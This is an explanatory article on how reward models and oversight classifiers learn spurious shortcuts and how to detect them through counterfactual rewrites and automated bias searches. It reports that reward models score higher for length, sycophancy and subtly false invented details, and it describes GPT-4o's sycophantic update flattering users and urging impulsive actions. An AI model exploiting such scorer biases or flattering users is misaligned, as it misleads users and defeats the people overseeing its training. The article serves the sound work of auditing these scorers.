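# Detecting and removing spurious shortcuts learned by reward models and classifiers

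## What a shortcut is and why training produces one

Nobody can write down helpfulness or harmfulness as a rule that a computer could check. Developers therefore collect examples that people have judged and train a neural network to reproduce the judgments. A reward model is one such network. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An oversight classifier is trained to flag an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states, for example as harmful or deceptive. Here, "scorer" means either one.

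In any set of examples, the property that the scorer is supposed to measure (the intended concept) is correlated with other properties. Good answers tend to be longer than bad ones, and harmful requests may tend to be ruder than harmless ones. A scorer can get most of its examples right by tracking length or rudeness instead. A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data and affects the score but is not part of the intended concept. It does little visible damage while it coincides with the intended concept, but when the two diverge, the score tracks the shortcut.

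### Learning from comparisons

People are bad at putting numbers on text. A rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, yet the same rater can often say with confidence which of two responses is better. Reward models therefore usually learn from pairs, through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

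P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when the rejected one leads by 2 points. This is logistic regression on score differences. The loss contains no term for why a response won. Preference labels, in the words of *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), "indicate which response is preferred but not why."

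Oversight classifiers typically learn from single items, each with a yes-or-no label. The usual loss has the same logistic form as the reward model's, with the item's score in place of the difference between two scores. It also doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the score.

### Predictive, encoded, used

A feature can be predictive, encoded or used, and these three claims are easy to confuse. A feature is predictive if knowing it helps to guess the label. This is a fact about the data, so we can establish it by counting, without a network. A feature is encoded if we can recover it from the network's activations, the vector of numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input. The standard check is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations to predict whether the feature is present. A feature is used if changing it changes the network's score.

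A feature is a shortcut only if the model uses it to compute its output. A reward model is built from a language model, so its activations encode a text's topic, language, tone and many other properties that may never affect the score. Finding that the activations encode length is therefore not evidence of a length bias. A correlation between length and the labels isn't evidence either, because the model may have learned to use a better feature.

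### Eighty pairs out of a hundred

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of responses, and the better response is also the longer one in 80 of them. A scorer that always prefers the longer response ranks those 80 pairs correctly and the other 20 incorrectly. It will also be right on about 80% of new pairs from the same source, so it looks like a decent reward model. But its accuracy falls to 50% on pairs where length and quality are unrelated, and to 0% on pairs where the better response is shorter. That 0% is its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst.

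A scorer can keep relying on length even when it has some grasp of quality. Suppose it also has a rough measure of quality that picks the better response in 75% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length. The weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are then the log-odds of the two cues, ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39 for length and ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 for quality. Because length has the larger weight, it decides every pair on which the cues disagree. The scorer therefore still misjudges all 20 pairs in which the longer response is worse, and its accuracy stays at exactly 80%. If the quality measure improves to 90%, its weight rises to 2.20 and the scorer follows quality whenever the two cues disagree. Length still affects the score, though, so a language model trained against the scorer can raise its score by writing longer responses.

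The shortcut is therefore a statistically correct use of a cue, given those training pairs, rather than a malfunction of training. How much the network relies on the cue depends on how well it can detect the quality the labels are meant to reflect.

More pairs of the same kind do not help, because a thousand pairs would split 800 to 200 and give the same weights. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) generalise this point to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They analyse log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, weighted sums of fixed features. Such a policy comes to rely on a spurious feature either because winners have more of it on average or because differences in it correlate with differences in the features that matter, which makes it predictive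 too. Both causes depend on the distribution the pairs come from, not on the number of pairs. Large networks may not behave like log-linear models, but the 80/20 arithmetic gives little reason to expect that more pairs alone would help.

### Where the correlations come from

**Annotators' tastes.** *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted formatting in the winning and losing responses of several preference datasets. In about 50,000 human judgments from LMSYS-Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, winners averaged 192 words and losers 160, and 39% of winners contained a list, compared with 32% of losers. In data from the AlpacaEval benchmark judged by GPT-4, 43% of winners had bold text, compared with 17% of losers. These counts alone do not prove that annotators prefer formatting, since better models may format more. But Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-4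 Turbo pairs of responses that were identical except that one had its bold text removed. It chose the bold version 89.5% of the time, which shows that the annotator itself was biased.

Tastes extend to content. Raters may like to hear that they are right, and a reward model fitted to their choices will then reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes such a tilt as a statistical footprint of the feedback, and shows that, for a reward model flexible enough to match the population's preferences exactly, the average bias of the labellers determines its direction. Instructing the annotator differently may not be enough. *From Constitutions to Control* fitted an interpretable reward model to the choices of Gemma, a Google language model, which had judged responses under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. That document discourages sycophancy,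 and the fitted weight on sycophancy still came out positive. (All five reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) showed sycophancy too.)

The rejected response in a pair may come from the same model as the chosen one, an earlier version of that model, an adversarial generator or a human writer. Its source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. One common method uses a strong model's answers as "chosen" and answers from the model being trained as "rejected". The label then indicates which model wrote the response, so any feature more common in the strong model's answers predicts the label.

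Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tried this with six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using DPO on 10,000 safety prompts. When GPT-4o supplied the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers by a wide margin. Jailbreak prompts succeeded more often against the resulting models than against models trained on pairs drawn entirely from their own outputs, with a reward model picking the best and the worst. The models scored about the same on general benchmarks. Wang and colleagues infer from the loss curves and the separability that the models had learned surface style instead of safety. They did not directly test which features the models used, and these were DPO-trained language models rather than reward models. Still, the loss would be unlikely to fall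 so quickly if the models were learning something subtle.

**Values inherited from the base model.** Developers build a reward model by further training a pretrained language model on comparisons, and the reward model keeps some of that model's value biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Across 54 such prompts, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about agency ("success", "skills"), and the Gemma-based models to words about communion ("love", "friends"). The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The same split appeared in the word probabilities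 of the underlying language models, before any reward training.

Off-the-shelf models differ in many ways, so the controlled experiments are stronger evidence. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data shrank the gap, and mitigating it required roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a striking gap, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves features of the base model.

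This evidence covers only one-word answers and two small base models. An inherited bias of this kind also fits the definition of a shortcut only loosely, because it need not predict anything in the preference data. It persists where the comparisons contain too little information to correct it.

**A preference for easily learned features.** Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple patterns first, which is known as simplicity bias. Length and bold text are simpler patterns than correctness. The Bradley–Terry loss adds to the advantage of whichever feature is learned first. Each pair pushes on the network in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen score minus the rejected one, so a pair that the network already ranks correctly pushes less. In the 100-pair example, each pair starts with a push of 0.5, for a total of 50 towards any feature that always favours the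 better response. Once the scorer has learned the best weight for length, each of the 80 agreeing pairs pushes with 0.2 and each of the 20 conflicting pairs with 0.8, for a total of 32. The signal for learning quality has dropped by about a third before the network has started to learn it. Some signal remains, so longer training could in principle make up part of the loss, but reward models often train for only one or two passes over the data.

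**Many reward functions fit the same preferences.** If length and quality had agreed in all 100 pairs, a scorer for quality, a scorer for length and any positive mixture of the two would rank every pair identically. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) stresses that more data does not remove this ambiguity. Even in the ideal case, comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model fix the reward only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and with real data a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Which of the fitting functions the network learns then depends on what it brought from pretraining and what it learns fastest.

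### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues also planted a bias in training data and measured its effect. They started from UltraFeedback, a public set of GPT-4-rated responses, kept 71,600 pairs with a clear difference in rating, and deleted every sample that contained the format they were studying (lists or bold text). Then they mixed in a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had that format and the rejected one was the same response without it. After training an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the mixture, they tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in the format. A model with no format bias would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

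| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported alone | 79.5% |

A share of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, the sampling error is up to 3.5 percentage points. The 57.5% for bold text without any biased data is therefore only suggestive, but the increase for lists from 51% to 77.5% is much larger than the sampling error.

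The set-up favoured the bias. The deletion had removed every natural pair that might have counteracted it, and in the planted pairs the model could lower the loss only by using the format. Ordinary data with 0.7% of such pairs might do less harm. But the experiment does show that a very small share of pairs can teach a model to favour a feature when the rest of the data provides no evidence about it, and a large preference dataset provides no evidence about a great many features.

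### Deciding that a feature is spurious

The training data does not label length as spurious, so someone has to decide whether it is, and the decision is not always obvious. A good answer to a medical question may be longer because it covers the exceptions. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) describes a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and gets a shallow outline in bullet points, from a model whose training data associated lists with thoroughness. The same format would suit instructions for changing a tyre. If a developer removes every effect of lists, good how-to guides will be underrated, but leaving the effect alone will produce outlines in place of essays. The developer therefore has to specify, as part of the intended concept, where the feature should count.

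There are two ways to define a scorer free of the shortcut. Under the strict one, the counterfactual definition, the score should not change when only the shortcut feature changes. Applying it requires a counterfactual pair, which is two texts that differ, as nearly as possible, in that feature alone. Such pairs are easy to make for bold text but hard to make for length, because extra words usually add content.

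The weaker, conditional definition requires only that the feature have no effect on average once the relevant features are held fixed. Lamparth and colleagues use a version of it to sort features by their relation to the true reward. They call a feature spurious if the expected reward does not depend on it, given the prompt and all the other listed features. They evaluate this over an audit distribution, a fixed set of texts for testing a scorer. The same condition is useful in practice because it can be checked on a scorer's output without editing any texts.

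The definitions can disagree. Take a scorer that adds a point for a list in a formal answer and subtracts a point for a list in a chatty one. Let correctness be the only relevant feature, and let half of the test answers be formal at every level of correctness, with or without lists. Among equally correct answers, those with lists then average the same score as those without, and the scorer passes the conditional test. Yet putting any single answer into list form moves its score by a point, so it fails the counterfactual test every time. (A win rate over many counterfactual pairs would come out at 50% and miss the problem too, since it is also an average.)

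An incomplete list of relevant features produces the opposite disagreement. If longer answers contain more worked examples and the list omits worked examples, length will appear to matter for quality even when everything on the list is held fixed, although padding an answer doesn't improve it. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition may classify length as relevant when it correlates with the true reward. They add that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features cause quality, and that separating features more finely requires interventions, trusted labels or further assumptions.

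### Two cases from deployment

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began rolling the update back within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because offline evaluations and tests with a small number of users looked good. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that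 had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem, so the ratings probably contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case from a year later, with better evidence about the reward. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Engineers compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher. The outputs were not counterfactual pairs, which would differ only in those words, so the ones with goblins may also have been more playful throughout. That would explain how the word became a stand-in for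 the style.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without that personality. OpenAI suspects a loop in which outputs containing the tic went into later training data. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add a written instruction to suppress the goblin mentions in its coding tool, Codex.

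## Testing whether a suspected feature moves the score

Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model favours cheerful responses. Comparing the average scores of cheerful and gloomy responses measures only a correlation, which can mislead badly because the two groups may differ in more than tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which the gloomy responses also have more typos. If the reward model penalises typos, the cheerful responses will score higher even if tone has no effect. As with training pairs, more data of the same kind won't help. The comparison can also hide a real effect of tone, for instance if the gloomy responses are better informed.

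The way out is to intervene: change the tone of a response, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the score moves.

### The counterfactual estimator

Take a prompt x and make a counterfactual pair of responses, one with the suspected feature A and one without it. Score both and subtract. Averaging over many prompts and pairs gives

effect of A = average of [ r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A) ]

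Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, call this quantity the bias strength, and statisticians would call it an average treatment effect. It works equally well for an oversight classifier, with the classifier's score in place of the reward. Three invented pairs show the arithmetic for bold text:

| Prompt | Score with bold | Score without bold | Difference |
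|---|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | 2.1 | 1.4 | +0.7 |
| Write a condolence note | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Compare two phone plans | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |

The estimate is +0.5 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.5 gives the bold version a 62% chance of beating the plain one. But three pairs are far too few. The standard error is 0.36, so the true effect could easily be zero. Pairing still helps a great deal. If the six scores came from six unrelated responses, the standard error would be 0.91, because scores vary more from prompt to prompt than between two versions of one response.

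Many studies instead report a win rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher (two out of three here). A win rate ignores the size of the differences, so a feature that adds a hundredth of a point to every response would have a win rate of 100%. The average difference reflects their size but depends on each reward model's scale. *One Bias After Another* measured an average gap between good and bad responses on the RewardBench 2 benchmark of 10.68 points for one 8-billion-parameter reward model and 2.81 for another, so half a point is a much bigger effect in the second. To compare models, Reber and colleagues therefore divide the differences by the spread of the scores.

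### Making the pairs

A few lines of code can strip the bold from a response, but to make it vaguer or more flattering, researchers ask a language model to rewrite it. The main risk is that the model also improves the text in other ways. Wang and colleagues prompt it to make a minimal edit that keeps the approximate length, style and tone, and to leave mistakes and harmful content alone unless the edit requires changing them. For tests of formatting, they also tell it to keep the factual content and all other formatting the same.

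Such instructions take trial and error. When Reber and colleagues gave GPT-4o a response that was a question, it often answered the question instead of rewriting it, so they had to tell it not to. They also found texts to which the feature doesn't apply. After two rewrites for sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes became a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". A test should leave out such texts, because their scores reflect the odd wording.

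An effect that appears with one rewriter may come from that rewriter's habits. Wang and colleagues used three rewriters from different providers (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and pooled the results. If all three produce the effect, the feature itself is the more likely cause, although a habit they share could also explain it. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini check the pairs. For 16 of the 17 features in their final test, it found the feature in at least 91.8% of the rewrites. For the other, long multi-sentence bullet points, the figure was 77.3%. GPT-5 mini also rated how little else had changed, and gave the vast majority of pairs 9 or 10 out of 10. Because it was also one of the rewriters, it's still worth having a person read a sample of the pairs.

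Adding a feature to responses can change the score by a different amount than removing it. Suppose 30 of 100 responses contain a list. Removing those lists might lower the score by 0.2 points on average, while adding lists to the other 70 might raise it by 0.8. The average effect of a list across all 100 responses is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62 points, which differs from the effect in either group. Reber and colleagues found that the two effects can differ substantially in real reward models, and they advise choosing the one that fits the question. A developer who worries that a language model will learn to add lists should use the 0.8-point effect of adding them.

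### When the rewrite changes something else

Reber and colleagues observed that when GPT-4o rewrites a text to change one feature, it nearly always corrects typos too, whatever the feature is. Comparing the scores of an original and its rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of the feature and the typo correction.

Their remedy is to rewrite twice. They have the model change the feature, then have it change the feature back, and compare the two rewrites with each other. The original drops out of the comparison. Both remaining texts have passed through the rewriter, so neither has typos. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. The difference for a single response is then

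- if the original has the feature: r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))
- if the original lacks it: r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

To test this method, which they call RATE, Reber and colleagues needed a feature with a known effect. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Its first rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel, had no typos and also scored −5.6. With a single rewrite, the estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the opening vowel lowered the score by two points. With the double rewrite, which compares the two rewrites, it is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. As they increased the share of misspelt words across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of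 averages moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Editing in both directions removes some of this error even without a second rewrite. Suppose tidying adds c points to any text. The single-rewrite estimate is then c points too low for responses that start with the feature, because the untidied original is the version with the feature, and c points too high for responses that start without it. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel. They could not cancel in the vowel experiment because only one group had typos to correct.

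Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Second, those side effects add to the score independently of the feature, so that, for example, fixing a typo changes the score by the same amount in a cheerful review as in a gloomy one.

The first assumption is hard to meet for length, because extra words usually bring extra content, and a second rewrite cannot undo that. Across several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with double rewriting than in the plain comparison of averages, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison. That comparison probably does inflate the effect, but the double-rewriting estimate still includes the effect of the extra content, so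 it doesn't isolate what padding does to the score.

The second rewrite is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But for most features, Wang and colleagues skip the second rewrite and use the original as the version without the feature, so their estimates include the effect of any tidying by the rewriter.

### Whether the effect is a fault

A feature can move the score for a good reason, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on the same pairs. The study used double rewriting to vary length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time. People usually preferred it too, so the four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on only about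 15% of the list pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people on a substantial share of the individual pairs. Comparing win rates alone would miss this disagreement.

Agreement with people doesn't show that a reward model is free of shortcuts either, since annotators' tastes are one source of them. In a sample of these reward models' training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response in a pair had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned this taste would agree with other people who share it, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the shortcut. Wang and colleagues use a strong language model as the judge instead of people. They count a feature as a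 bias if it raises the reward while the judge prefers the version without it. This test is practical to run inside an automated search for new biases.

### Five reward models on questions with known answers

Questions with a single correct answer leave little room for disagreement about taste. *One Bias After Another* uses them to test five open reward models: an older one built on the language model DeBERTa, three newer ones from Skywork, and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The newer ones rank at or near the top of RewardBench 2.

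The length test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and one correct answer (171 words on average) and one incorrect answer (184 words) were kept. The same model then rewrote the correct answer to be at least two to three times longer with the same result, which brought the average to 477 words. Each problem therefore has a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer. If length has no effect, the reward model should score the concise and verbose versions above the incorrect answer equally often. The first two columns of figures below show how often each version scored higher than the incorrect answer. The last two come from tests of hedging and of agreement with the user.

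| Reward model | Correct answer wins, concise | Correct answer wins, verbose | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
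| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing on concise answers, so its 83.7% on verbose ones almost certainly reflects their length. The four newer models instead lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and *One Bias After Another* concludes that such curation can overcorrect. Some of the drop may be justified, because a small model that pads out a solution can make it confusing or introduce mistakes.

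Correlations alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. On RewardBench 2, the scores of all four newer models rise with length (rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47). But those correlations compare different texts, and the longer ones may be better.

**Hedging.** The hedging test compares "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". The researchers argue that a reward model that can do the task should produce this ordering:

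r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect)

None of the five reward models reliably scores a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy on this comparison by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time. It scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one in 0.7% of cases. The penalty depends little on whether the reward model can identify the correct answer, since it still scored the direct wording higher every time on the maths questions it got wrong. The pairs come from a fixed template, so no rewriter could have affected the results. But the test covers only one way of hedging, and a softer phrase might lower the score less.

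A counterfactual edit can also change the prompt. One study moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions and measured how much accuracy varied. The standard deviation across positions ranged from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to 27.7 points for DeBERTa on maths. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence instead, DeBERTa did better with the correct option last, and the newer models generally did better with it first.

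**Agreement with the user.** For this test, the researchers kept only questions where the reward model gave the correct option the highest score. They then added a sentence to the user's message that suggested a wrong answer. An unbiased reward model would never switch to that answer, but the five tested did so in about 24% to 63% of cases. DeBERTa followed the user's suggestion almost equally often when it was wrong (63.3%) and when it was right (60.2%). The Allen Institute's model followed wrong suggestions 58.3% of the time and correct ones 99.6% of the time.

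**Writing style.** The last test checks whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that resembles a particular language model's output. For each of 4,800 responses, the researchers computed the average log-probability per byte under one language model and subtracted the median under nine others. A high value means the text is unusually typical of the first model. The rank correlation with the reward had an average absolute value of about 0.1. It reached 0.37 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

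These correlations don't establish that style contaminates the reward, though *One Bias After Another* treats them as evidence that it does. Like the comparison of cheerful and gloomy responses, this test is weak because it doesn't change the text. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may just be better than average. A stronger test would rewrite the same content in the styles of several models and compare the scores.

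### Why pooled prompts can hide a shortcut

A feature's effect on the score can depend heavily on the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features, including bold text, lists and emojis, on Skywork-V2-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B in the table above). On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of instruction and preference datasets, only bold text raised the score. On 64 prompts that asked for a how-to guide to an everyday task, lists also raised the score substantially.

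The broad test missed this because it averages over all prompts. Suppose one prompt in twenty asks for a how-to guide, and using a list raises the score by 2 points on those prompts but lowers it by 0.1 points on all others. The pooled effect is 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.005 points, which no realistic test could distinguish from zero. A language model trained against this scorer would still learn to write how-to guides as lists.

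The preference may be legitimate for how-to guides. The two sets of prompts also differ in more than topic, because a language model wrote the how-to prompts while the broad ones came from existing datasets. But the same averaging would hide an unwanted preference, and the hedging results vary just as much. The Allen Institute's model scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one in 5.6% of cases on maths questions and 62.6% on PlausibleQA, a set of general questions with plausible wrong answers, so the average of 34% would describe neither result well.

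A developer should therefore run the estimator separately on each kind of prompt where the feature could plausibly matter, and choose those groups before seeing any results. Testing more groups produces more false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, twenty groups with no real effect will produce one apparent effect on average. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests limits these false alarms, and Wang and colleagues apply a correction of this kind when they screen many features at once. With the stricter threshold, each group needs more pairs to detect an effect of the same size.

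## Searching for shortcuts nobody has suspected

In a counterfactual test, someone has to name a feature before a rewriter can add or remove it, and researchers naturally name features they already suspect, such as length, lists and flattery. No complete list of possible features exists. A developer testing only suspected features would be unlikely to test for a preference for the word "goblin", and OpenAI traced that preference only after the word had spread through ChatGPT's output.

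A search has to produce the hypotheses as well as test them. The main approaches need different kinds of access, and each has a blind spot:

| Search | What it needs | What it returns | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every one-token answer | Scores | A ranking of tokens | Anything that takes more than one token |
| Propose features and vary them | Scores, a rewriter, a judge | Features described in words | Biases that the judge shares |
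| Train a model to explain scores | Scores, a rewriter, pairs of responses | Reasons for each preference | Features that don't differ within the pairs |
| Generate failures | Scores for unfinished responses, a language model's token probabilities | Individual texts with wrong scores | The reason for the failure |
| Describe the preference data | Labelled pairs | Features that predict the labels | Biases inherited from pretraining |

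### Scoring every one-token answer

When answers are very short, researchers can score every possible one without starting from a hypothesis. Christian and colleagues did this by ranking the whole vocabulary, and found patterns that few people would have thought to test for. The reward models overvalued tokens that are common in ordinary text, and their rankings changed with the framing of the prompt. Some models also had worrying biases towards particular identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness.

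This search finds every shortcut among the answers it covers, but it can cover only very short answers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10 billion two-token answers, and shortcuts such as padding or flattery need whole sentences.

### Proposing features and varying them

To search among full-length responses, Wang and colleagues have a language model propose features in words. They applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, using only its inputs and outputs. For each topic, the search runs as follows:

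1. **Write prompts.** The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, such as Python debugging and belief in conspiracy theories. Language models expanded each into a set of prompts. Searching topic by topic makes it possible to find preferences that exist only there.
2. **Propose features.** Six open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and lists features that distinguish the two ends. It sees the scores in reverse, so it looks for faults in the answers that actually scored highest. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, because it might otherwise repeat the well-known ones. Merging similar proposals leaves 64 candidates.
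3. **Test them.** A rewriter adds each feature to responses for 16 or 32 prompts. The average change in reward is the feature's bias strength. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also compares the two versions, which gives a win rate for the version with the feature.
4. **Select.** The search drops the candidates with the weakest effect on the reward, then those the judge likes most. It keeps those closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
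5. **Vary the survivors.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the testing starts again. Five rounds test 320 candidates and leave 10.

Some of the 320 will look good by luck, so Wang and colleagues retest the final candidates on new prompts with three rewriters. A candidate passes if it raises the reward and the judge prefers the version without it, both at the 5% level after correcting for the number of candidates. They then remove duplicates and keep only the candidates they consider undesirable. This left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics.

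A final test on unseen prompts used a stricter threshold of 1% and required the effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge. Requiring two rewriters is useful because their edits can differ greatly. When they added a false claim to have searched for information, one rewriter's versions gained 2.68 points on average and another's only 0.19.

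The strangest candidate was triple spaces between words, which emerged on questions about political opinions. One of the sampled responses happened to contain a typo, and the search developed the idea from there:

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
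| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward, so a search that kept only features with a positive effect would have stopped before reaching spacing. At the last step, the search accepted a somewhat lower reward in exchange for a much lower win rate. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spaces on the other topics, the effect appeared on most conversational prompts that asked for plain text. A language model trained against this reward model may never learn to use triple spaces, because it would rarely produce them to begin with and so would rarely be rewarded for them.

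Invented evidence is a more serious case. For questions about plausible but made-up events, the search produced the suggestion of adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Researchers reading the results suspected that this was a special case of a broader bias, so they wrote their own feature: specific invented details that are subtly false. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points (plus or minus 0.51), but the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point lead corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred.

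Some of the other candidates may have the wrong description. In several of the published examples, the original response is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the rewrite adds a sentence. The reward might rise because almost any sentence improves on a bare refusal. Adding a neutral sentence to the same refusals would test this.

### How much the search misses

Thirteen of the 20 topics produced no candidates, which could mean there was nothing to find or the search failed. To measure how often the search fails, Wang and colleagues planted biases and checked whether the language model proposed them in step 2. They chose three features that a simple pattern match can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used two copies of one reward model, one as the reward model and the other as the judge. Whenever a response had the feature, they added a fixed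 bonus to the first copy's score and subtracted it from the second's. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

The language model could propose the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The feature's frequency in the sampled responses mattered more. Detection worked best when a substantial share of responses had the feature and a substantial share lacked it. The rates are rough because each condition had only ten trials. The test covered only the proposal step.

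A feature that no sampled response contains can't be proposed directly, but later variations can produce it. In the final test, 5 of the 17 candidates, including triple spaces, appeared in 0.0% of the original responses. Finding such features is the best argument for searching in several rounds. Wang and colleagues also compared testing 320 candidates in one, three or five rounds. Five rounds gave the best results and one round the worst, but they ran each version only once, and only six topics yielded anything.

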